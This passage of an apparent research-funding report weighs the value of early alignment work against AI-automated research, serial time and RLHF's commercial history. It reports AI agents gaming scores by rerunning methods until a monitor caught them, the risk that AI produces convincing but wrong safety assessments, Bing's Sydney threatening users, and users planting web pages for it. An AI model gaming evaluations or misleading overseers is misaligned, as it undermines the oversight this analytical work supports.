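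The carry-over is the ratio of the two, 36/156, or 0.23. The table applies the same calculation to other cases. Where it gives a number of AI workers, they are assumed to join the imaginary field of 300 people from earlier and to each do as much work as one person.

| Crunch time | Who does alignment research during it | Total, in months of work | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | Nobody, because events move too fast | 36 | 1 |
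| 1 week | People and AI, at ten times human speed | 38 | 0.94 |
| 12 months | People only | 48 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | People and 100 AI workers | 52 | 0.69 |
| 12 months | People and AI, at ten times human speed | 156 | 0.23 |
| 5 years | People and AI, at ten times human speed | 636 | 0.06 |
| 12 months | People and 50,000 AI workers | 2,048 | 0.02 |

A company's choices about its AI workforce can matter as much as the length of takeoff. If it assigns 100 of 100,000 AI workers to alignment, as in Cotra's example, early progress keeps more than two thirds of its value. If it assigns half of them, early progress keeps about 2%. Alignment research would need 2,700 AI workers, less than 3% of the total, to reach ten times human speed. So a funder who doubts that companies will keep their promises should value an early month much more than one who believes them, even if the two funders agree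 on when takeoff starts and how long it lasts.

In the first table's starting case, a grant brings a method forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by a quarter of a month. The net benefit is about +0.39 percentage points with 100 AI workers and −0.01 with 50,000. The negative result is somewhat misleading because the calculation leaves *d* unchanged. If spillover removes a week from the quiet period before the crunch, 50,000 AI workers will easily make up for that week too. Shortening the crunch itself would be much worse, since each month of crunch time in the 156-month example contains ten months of work.

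For the same reason, some early work is worth far more than its share of the total. Suppose a grant produces a better way to check AI research, which lets people trust AI labour one month sooner. That adds about ten months of work, or nine if people would have done their usual month's work in the meantime. The original formula can't capture this through *k*, which has a maximum of 1, so a funder using it should enter roughly ten months of progress instead of one. A tool that makes all the crunch labour 5% more productive would add six months.

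The example treats all labour as interchangeable, but a hundred AIs working in parallel can't skip ahead when each insight depends on the one before. It also treats alignment research as a single activity, even though the carry-over depends on the kind of work. A training method that AI could rediscover in a day has almost no carry-over, while a stockpile, a treaty or a way of checking AI's work may keep all its value, because AI can't replace it quickly or can't get started without it. A funder therefore needs to know which kinds of work AI can take over.

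### Failures that people can already measure

AI has done best on alignment problems that come with a score. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented AI agents that searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI smarter than themselves. Scores ran from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 100%, where it reaches its full ability. The agents reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers reached 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain vanished in production, so the agents may have become very good at the test without finding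 a method that a company could use.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and tried it on a small model by training it for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. They could then see the score and what the other agents had tried before starting again.

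The study made it fairly hard for the agents to cheat. They had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a further benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

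Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on each of the seven the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. The conditions were unequal, though, because the humans had up to eight hours to think of an idea and couldn't test and improve it, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

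In another experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. They did about equally well either way. So for this kind of problem, a grant that pays a person to think of a new training method a few months early probably has low carry-over.

Earlier human work still mattered a great deal. Researchers had built the benchmarks that the agents used to measure their success, and had published the methods that the agents developed further. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% built on a synthetic-data technique from 2023. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 29.4% with it. Each version was run only once, so this is weak evidence that AI can build on early research without making it worthless.

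In the result closest to crunch time, Claude Sonnet 5 aligned an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The training used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, measured with the same kind of audit it was trying to improve on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which companies would need to know before relying on them.

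A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance, and none produced a method that the study reported. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, which describes the agents' work more accurately.

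### Research without a score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

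They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, except for one bug fix in the software that ran them. They had read the literature well and started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting the papers, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

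Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems on one of the questions, and the agents' papers were bad enough that reviewer bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result may not hold for long. Most of the colleagues they surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering.

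People also still seem to be better than AI at helping to create the tests themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people directing AI agents to create benchmarks, and found that the people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas gave their agents no advantage, but this is consistent because those agents already had benchmarks to aim at. Together, the two results suggest that a new way of measuring an alignment failure has a higher carry-over than a new way of fixing one that people can already measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents aren't good enough at locating reward hacking, so people can't yet rely on AI to check other AIs' research for it.

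### Research that nobody can check

More AI labour may add little to safety, or even reduce it, if people can't tell good research from bad. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Some alignment questions have no clear test, and people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers can't safely give a very powerful AI the chance to take over and see whether it tries. They have to study weaker models and indirect signs, then judge how much these reveal about the powerful one.

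Human researchers make mistakes about this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. If developers train AI on human approval, its remaining errors will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten share the same blind spot, that chance is 20%. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous AI first.

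One plausible reply, from *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is that AI could do a huge amount of experimental work on the checking methods themselves, including ways to detect scheming. Another, from the blog post *Alignment is not solved*, is that even if research judgement stays with people, automating all the engineering would let them get far more done. If judgement takes up a fifth of a researcher's time, for example, and AI makes the rest almost instantaneous, each researcher could work up to five times as fast.

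With 36 months of work beforehand and a 12-month crunch, that would bring the total to 96 months and the carry-over to 0.38, between the 0.23 for problems on which AI works at ten times human speed and the 0.75 for problems on which it is no help. On these invented numbers, an early month spent on a problem that AI can't help with is worth about three times as much as one spent on a problem it is good at, even to a funder who is certain that takeoff will last exactly a year.

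## Can more researchers buy a month, or does the work need calendar time?

The carry-over calculations treated months of work as interchangeable, so that ten researchers could do ten months of work in one month. Some research can be divided this way. For example, a company can measure how often its model lies across a thousand kinds of question by giving a hundred people ten kinds each. But nobody can test a training method before someone has invented it, and hiring more testers won't speed up the invention. Serial time is the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps needs, however many people work on it.

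### Which months are worth saving

Suppose a company needs to complete four steps before it can rely on a method for preventing deception (the numbers are invented). Researchers spend 6 months building a benchmark for deception, then 12 months developing a training method that does well on it, and then the company runs a 6-month trial. The trial also needs a tool for inspecting the model's internals, which a separate team can build in 10 months, starting at the same time as the benchmark work. The four steps take 24 months in total, and the inspection team has 8 months to spare.

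Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. Here it runs through the benchmark, the method and the trial. A grant brings the finish date forward only if it speeds up a step on that path.

| What the grant does | Months until everything is ready | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0 |
| Finishes the inspection tool 1 month sooner | 24 | 0 |
| Finishes the training method 1 month sooner | 23 | 1 |
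| Finishes the training method 9 months sooner | 16 | 8 |

The last grant saves 8 months instead of 9 because the trial now has to wait for the inspection tool.

The team building the inspection tool could truthfully report that a grant had saved it a month. In the formula, *s* would be 1, but *v* would be close to zero because nothing was waiting for the tool. Funders rarely know which step will hold up the others. A funder who thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspection tool will be that step might count a month saved there as about a fifth of a month.

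*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which examines when a crash programme could build AGI, gives two conditions that also matter for alignment. Money speeds up research most when people can try several approaches at once and test each one quickly. In the Anthropic study described above, AI agents could try out a training method in about 30 minutes, so more agents meant more useful attempts. But if a flaw only shows up after a model has been in use for six months, researchers can run just two rounds of testing a year, however large their budget.

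### Soares's 25-year chains

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, thinks serial time is the scarce resource. He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research.

Of these 1,000 person-years, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic figure is 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that four people can work on at once, but nobody can finish any piece in less than 25 years.

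Forty people could therefore do everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the parallel work. With 184 people, the parallel work would be over in five years, and 180 of them would have nothing to do for the next twenty, because the long pieces would take 25 years even with ten thousand people.

Suppose that AGI is 26 years away, which leaves a year to spare. Someone proposes a project that would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but bring AGI two years closer. AGI would then arrive after 24 years, when each of the four long pieces still needed another year. Soares calls this a death sentence. He uses the model to reject a common defence of research that makes AI more capable, that it advances alignment even more, because the alignment gain may consist entirely of parallel work that was never going to be the bottleneck.

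Soares has also said that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that two good ones working together don't make twice the progress of one. If he is right, the number of people in the field is a poor predictor of how soon they will solve its hardest problems.

Soares expects long chains of serial work because of the history of mathematics and physics. Advances such as general relativity seem to need years of rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which persist until a new generation has learned enough of the technical machinery to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join. Soares considers even 25 years optimistic. But he doesn't think all alignment work is serial. Many people can observe current models' behavior in parallel,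 whereas a theory of what it means for a mind to have a goal probably has to develop step by step.

One objection is that all these examples are theoretical, and engineering often goes much faster when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. Defenders of the model reply that engineers can divide up a problem only once somebody has worked out roughly what a solution would look like, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage.

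### How much depends on the numbers

Losing two years is a death sentence in Soares's example only because 25 years of work fit into 26 years but not into 24. If AGI were 30 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the long pieces would be late anyway. Taken literally, the model implies that a 25-year chain started in November 2026 would end in late 2051, after every central date in the table of forecasts above. Alignment would then fail even without the two-year loss, so the loss would make no difference.

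It makes more sense to treat the length of the chain as unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 45 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the chance of finishing the chain in time is 21/40, or 52.5%. Losing two years lowers it to 19/40, or 47.5%, a serious loss of five percentage points rather than certain failure.

Whether the project is worth that loss depends on what would have happened to the parallel work without it. If other people would certainly have done the work, the project just lowers the chance of success by five points. If nobody else would have done it, alignment was bound to fail, and the project raises the chance of success from zero to 47.5%. The project therefore does harm only if the parallel work was at least about 90% likely to get done anyway (47.5/52.5). Soares thinks this work isn't the bottleneck, but the toy model assumes that and includes no evidence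 for it.

His argument is stronger when AGI is close. If AGI is ten years away, losing two years cuts the chance of finishing the chain from 12.5% to 7.5%, and the project does harm if the parallel work was more than 60% likely to get done anyway.

### If today's methods are nearly good enough

Paul Christiano disagrees with Soares about what kind of problem alignment is. In a 2018 podcast interview, he said it was somewhat more likely than not that researchers could make something like existing machine-learning systems safe. Much of the remaining work would then be building, testing and debugging training methods, which a large team can divide among its members. Christiano also expected many more machine-learning researchers to work on alignment as the danger became more obvious. If he is right on both points, losing some calendar time early on matters much less than in Soares's model, because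 many more researchers can do useful work later.

Christiano guessed that there was a 50–60% chance that his view would look clearly better than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's in hindsight, and a 10–20% chance of the reverse. A funder who gives Soares's model a 15% chance of being right, with AGI 26 years away and the chain lengths above, would put the harm from losing two years at 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 percentage points. That is about 0.03 points per month, roughly a third of the starting value of *d* in the formula. This estimate is closer to a minimum, because it leaves out every other way lost time could hurt.

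In the same interview, Christiano described a view common among effective altruists that the speed of progress matters little compared with the order in which technologies arrive. This was part of why he found general research in mathematics and computer science less appealing. Applied to alignment, this view implies that if all research ran 10% faster, safety methods and dangerous AI would both arrive sooner, but the safety methods would be no more likely to arrive first.

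Speeding up both AI and alignment leaves the balance between them unchanged only if the speedup is proportional. Doubling everyone's budget would probably bring AGI forward, since companies can spend the money on more chips and experiments, but it might do very little for an alignment researcher in the twelfth year of a 25-year chain of insights. Helping each researcher think faster would come closer to preserving the balance. If companies can build AGI mainly by scaling up what they already have, rather than through a long series of new insights, more money and staff for everyone would speed up AI more than alignment.

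### Do AI workers escape the limit?

Economists often model research with a formula in which more researchers always help, but each addition helps less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this version:

**growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)**

*S* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology. The constant α sets the overall productivity of research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel, and the paper sets it at 3/4. At that value, progress is about 1.7 times as fast with twice as many researchers, and about 5.6 times as fast with ten times as many.

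The number of AI researchers could grow far more than that. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), once AI does all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold. Under the formula, progress would then be about 32 times as fast. With a million times as many researchers, a year of progress would take 17 minutes, which is impossible if any of it depends on an hour-long experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that λ might fall as the workforce grows, because AI researchers could do the most easily divided tasks first.

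In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) goes further and argues that people can use only so much research labour at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and in his model progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the tools for dividing it up.

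He sees two bottlenecks in AI research. Experiments and training runs contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten any single one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

AI workers should coordinate much better than people. New copies can start with everything earlier ones knew and share code and experimental records, without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. For now, the shared blind spots described above are a further limit. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

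In a small experiment, *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one AI "laboratory" with three that worked in parallel on improving an accuracy score. The three reached high scores sooner, but they cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the one, and some of their work was redundant. The extra labour saved calendar time inefficiently, even on a task that could be scored quickly and clearly. Research on what it means for a mind to have a goal would probably be much harder to divide up.

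AI workers could help more with a serial problem by being fast than by being numerous. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces takes 20 years of thinking and 5 years of waiting for experiments or for people to check the results. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would need 7 years, 2 for thinking and 5 for waiting. An infinitely fast AI would still need 5. If takeoff lasts a year, neither would finish in time. Halving the wait would save the first AI two and a half years, more than it spends thinking. A funder who believes this should value faster experiments and faster checking of research. The example also supports Cotra's advice to start now on work that inherently takes a long time.

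The same limits apply to research that makes AI more powerful, so they might also slow takeoff and leave more calendar time for alignment. Trammell thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion of technology, but if the tools for dividing up research improve too slowly, growth could settle at a higher rate instead of accelerating indefinitely. He says hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, to find the point where extra agents stop helping.

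### Speeding up one method or delaying AI

If alignment is short of calendar time, delaying dangerous AI may do more good than speeding up any one method. Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, argued for this, and the post recommended that roughly 40–60% of alignment researchers work on it. A reader summed up the case as an inequality. A researcher should try to buy time if

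**m × p > n**

where *n* is the number of months of alignment research the person could do before powerful AI arrives, *m* is the number of months by which they could delay it, and *p* is the number of people who would use the extra time for alignment research. Someone with ten years left has *n* = 120. With 300 alignment researchers, a delay of 0.4 months, or about 12 days, would match everything that person could do in those ten years. Another reader guessed that only about 30 people were really pushing the field forward, in which case the delay would have to be 4 months.

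The inequality assumes an average researcher. Someone ten times as productive would have to achieve ten times the delay. It also assumes that delaying AI and doing research don't affect each other, although a striking research result might persuade a government to slow AI down. Finally, it counts every month of delay as equal, although a month gained during crunch time could be worth many ordinary months. A careful company that slows down today might lose the lead it would need to slow down during crunch time.

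A commenter under Akash's post doubted that one person could cause enough delay. If about 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, buying time looks about 100 times less efficient than research. One way to get this figure is to suppose that a person can cancel out the work of one average AI developer. Doing so for a month delays AI by 1/30,000 of a month, which gives the 300 alignment researchers time for a combined hundredth of a month of extra work. The person could instead have done a full month of research. The comparison is fair for someone who talks a single developer into quitting, but much less informative about someone who helps to pass a law that applies to every company at once.

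The inequality also adds up everyone's months, which Soares says doesn't work for the hardest problems. His objection strengthens the case for delay. Suppose AGI is due one month before all four of his 25-year pieces are finished. A grant that speeds up one piece by a month achieves nothing, because the other three are still late. A month's delay lets all four finish in time, even if it attracts no new researchers. A funder who accepts Soares's model should therefore set *d*, the harm from losing a month, far above *v*, the benefit of getting one method a month sooner.

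## Would AI companies have adopted the method anyway?

The calculations so far use an assumed number of months saved by a grant. The actual number depends on what companies would have done without the grant. A company that expects to profit from an alignment method has good reason to develop it itself. Inevitable adoption is the claim that companies would have developed or adopted a method anyway because it is profitable. The best-documented argument about this claim concerns RLHF, which safety researchers developed and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

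### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about the method in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before then thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, as did many alignment researchers. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would make a more convincing demonstration. In the 2017 paper that followed, programs learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

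Getting RLHF to work on language models took longer. An early prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to have it working in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now calls about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who saw RLHF as a first step towards having AIs debate in front of a human judge, started a larger team in 2018. The team finished its first language project in 2019, and had to build much of its own infrastructure while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. The idea was also less obvious then than it looks now. Huyen (2023), in an explainer on RLHF, recalls that five years earlier reinforcement learning and language processing were almost separate fields, with different software and different ways of running experiments.

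Irving later left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some of his colleagues then began adding it to them. Their work led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022. Human raters liked the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) at least as much as those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A smaller model is much cheaper to run, so even a company that didn't care about safety could see the value of this. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* predicted it would be a big deal and recommended it even to people interested only in capabilities.

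The InstructGPT result is good evidence that RLHF had commercial value by 2022. It is weaker evidence of how much value, because it measured raters' preferences rather than sales, and it doesn't show who else would have discovered the method or when. Developers could already pay to use OpenAI's instruction-following models, but the public took little notice until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

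### Christiano and Habryka

Later that month, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that somebody was certain to think of the method and use it sooner or later, because companies need it more as their models improve, and it keeps getting easier. Future models might even predict human judgements well enough that companies would hardly need to collect any. He thought that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem sooner and steered companies towards a cleaner, more flexible method than the hacks they might otherwise have used.

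Oliver Habryka disagreed at length with a researcher who had done the work, in the comments under the post. Habryka was evaluating grant applications for the Long-Term Future Fund at the time. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists him as one of the fund's four permanent managers.

Habryka pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline, except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of the same people worked there. He also thought ChatGPT came too long after GPT-3 to be called inevitable. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. Christiano replied that OpenAI had greatly improved its models in between and had already introduced InstructGPT, so the gap doesn't show that the product was otherwise finished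 and lacked only RLHF.

Christiano cited John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as evidence that others would have done the work. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed, so Christiano thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced. He argued that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stopped, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

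Evidence from the wider industry gives Habryka's point some support. In May 2023, Huyen reported that hardly anyone used RLHF except OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind isn't an independent case either, because Irving had moved there from OpenAI. But a company might have ignored RLHF because it had no model good enough to make it worthwhile.

Christiano also argued that companies could have managed without RLHF. The main substitute is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained this way and a later one trained with RLHF, and the comparisons Christiano had seen showed a real but modest difference between them. He thought ChatGPT had taken off because ordinary people could easily talk to it and hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably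 by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. On this view, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by less than four months.

Habryka replied that good examples take a lot of work to write and give a company less precise control, especially over the offensive or controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano blamed those failures mainly on the models being much weaker. Another commenter suggested that the two methods might produce similar good answers but differ more in how often they produce terrible ones, which could matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

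Users' impressions don't settle this. One commenter who had tried chatting with the supervised model found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. But ChatGPT also seemed to remember more of a conversation, which has no obvious connection to RLHF.

Christiano thought he and Habryka disagreed about more than RLHF. He tends to explain how a technology develops by fundamentals, such as how good the models are and how much money is available, whereas he thought Habryka gave luck a larger role. Two funders with these outlooks could read the same history and disagree by years about when a method would otherwise have arrived.

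### Was Sydney a failed substitute?

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users. In a comment on the post *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and he later added that he had been right. Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, summarised the suspected reasons: Microsoft wanted to beat Google to the market, and OpenAI may have been unwilling to share its years of user feedback.

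Habryka took Sydney as a test of Christiano's claim about substitutes for RLHF. Microsoft had apparently used the next best method on a more advanced model than ChatGPT's, and Habryka thought the result was not a viable product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

One reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, but OpenAI's supervised model did not, and neither did an early version of Google's LaMDA, which was also trained without RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical enough to offer a bet. He expected Sydney to fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

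Branwen noted that Sydney could also search the web and that some users planted pages for it to find, an attack ChatGPT didn't face. But he also partly supported Habryka, writing that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a model will behave with hostile users. The modest difference Christiano had seen between OpenAI's two models might therefore understate RLHF's value to a company worried about its reputation.

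Sydney shows that a rushed substitute could fail badly in public, but it is much weaker evidence about what a careful company could have achieved with supervised training and another six months. If no substitute would have sold, that supports Christiano's argument as well as Habryka's. A company with a powerful model that it can't safely sell has a strong reason to develop what is missing, so the more RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success, the harder competitors would have looked for it. It is unclear how long they would have taken. OpenAI's team began working with language models in 2017 and needed about two years to finish its first language project, though a company starting in 2023 would have had better models and far more money.

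### When few people are looking

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, arguing that markets become efficient only when people with the relevant information compete hard to exploit it. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure. So a useful method could go unused for years, even if it seemed obvious to the people who knew about it.

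Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Hardly anyone used it in those years, even though it took little effort and had obvious commercial value. After it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable.

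This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that profitable ideas never go unused. But the same reasoning suggests that companies adopt them faster now. Far more people and money have gone into finding ways to improve language models since ChatGPT was released, so a method that would have taken years to be adopted in 2019 might take months in 2026. Even if Christiano was wrong about 2019, a funder could therefore be right to expect companies to adopt a profitable new method soon.

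Conjecture also worries about what happens if everyone reasons this way. Suppose three safety groups are working on the same method and will finish in months 10, 11 and 12, and no company would otherwise have it before month 34 (these numbers are invented). If the first group stops, the method arrives one month later. If the second or third stops, nothing changes. Each group can truthfully say that its work makes little difference, but together they bring the method and any spillover forward by two years.

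A funder who pays for only one of the groups should count at most one month. A funder who pays for all three should count 24 months, whether the effect is good or bad, because none of the groups would have done the work without that funder's money. This difference alone can lead large and small funders to disagree about the same research.

### Credit and blame shrink together

If companies would soon have developed a method anyway, a grant for it did less harm by making AI more useful. For the same reason, it did less good by making AI safer. Suppose companies would have had the method *L* months after the grantee. The speedup, *s*, is then *L*. Suppose also that each month in which companies have the method early brings dangerous AI closer by *f* months, so that the spillover, *c*, is *f* × *L*. The formula from the beginning becomes

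**net value = L × (k × v − f × d)**

*L* multiplies both the gain and the loss, so if companies would have adopted the method anyway, the grant's net effect may be smaller, but a harmful grant doesn't become a good one. If a company would have released the same method the next day, the grant did almost no harm, and almost all of the money was wasted.

The first table in this report assumed that inevitable adoption would cut the speedup from six months to one but leave the spillover at a quarter of a month, which gave a net of +0.025 percentage points. If the spillover also falls to a sixth, the net is +0.046, exactly a sixth of the starting value. The funder who combined inevitable adoption with a carry-over of 0.05 thought the grant did harm, at −0.02, but with the smaller spillover the net is just above zero. The table's lower figures are right only if the spillover came from something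 that competitors wouldn't have reproduced, such as the publicity around one product.

Habryka complained of a double standard of this kind. He recalled safety researchers telling him in the years before ChatGPT that their work on RLHF mattered because RLHF might well not happen without them. In his view, those researchers couldn't later excuse RLHF's commercial effects by saying it would have happened anyway. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering what Christiano had said, and Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen.

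The symmetry can break if companies would have used a substitute instead of developing the same method later. If the substitute sells just as well but is less safe, the grant adds almost no spillover, because customers would have had an equally useful product. The safety benefit, however, lasts as long as companies would have stuck with the substitute. Christiano's point about steering companies away from hacks is an argument of this type, but it conflicts somewhat with his suspicion that supervised training and RLHF carry similar risks in equally useful models. If so, replacing one with the other did little to improve safety directly, and most of the benefit has to come from the later research that RLHF made possible.

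### A head start before the method pays

Christiano offers another argument against the symmetry, based on timing. He said that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done so once it did. Researchers can use a method as soon as it exists, but spillover starts only when the method becomes profitable, and by then companies would be developing it anyway.

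Suppose a safety team finishes a method in month 0, but models are too weak for companies to profit from it until month 36. Without the team, companies would start work in month 36 and take a year, so the method would arrive in month 48. The team therefore gives researchers the method 48 months sooner, but companies can profit from it only 12 months sooner. In that case, it is legitimate to count 48 months as benefit and only 12 as spillover.

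The table varies the assumptions about how long companies would take to adopt the method once it is worthwhile for them, and when researchers can first do something useful with it. All the numbers are again invented.

| Researchers can use it from | Companies would need | Head start for research | Head start for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| Month 0 | 0 months | 36 months | 0 months |
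| Month 0 | 24 months | 60 months | 24 months |
| Month 36 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Month 40 | 12 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Month 40 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |

Christiano's argument works well in the first three rows. In the fourth, researchers can't use the method until models are good enough to make it worthwhile, so researchers and companies get equal head starts. In the fifth, the follow-up research needs even better models, so companies benefit from the early start for longer than researchers do.

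The fifth row resembles part of what happened with RLHF. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have worked only with later models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the most convincing argument that his work had little impact, because the team could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models.

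Other benefits came right away. The team gained experience turning an alignment idea into a working system, and other researchers could study how RLHF fails instead of guessing. Christiano thinks a lot of earlier alignment research addressed problems that RLHF already solves, so learning this in 2019 presumably saved some people from wasted work. Nobody has measured the value of these gains, but it is probably less than the value of a several-year head start on debate would have been.

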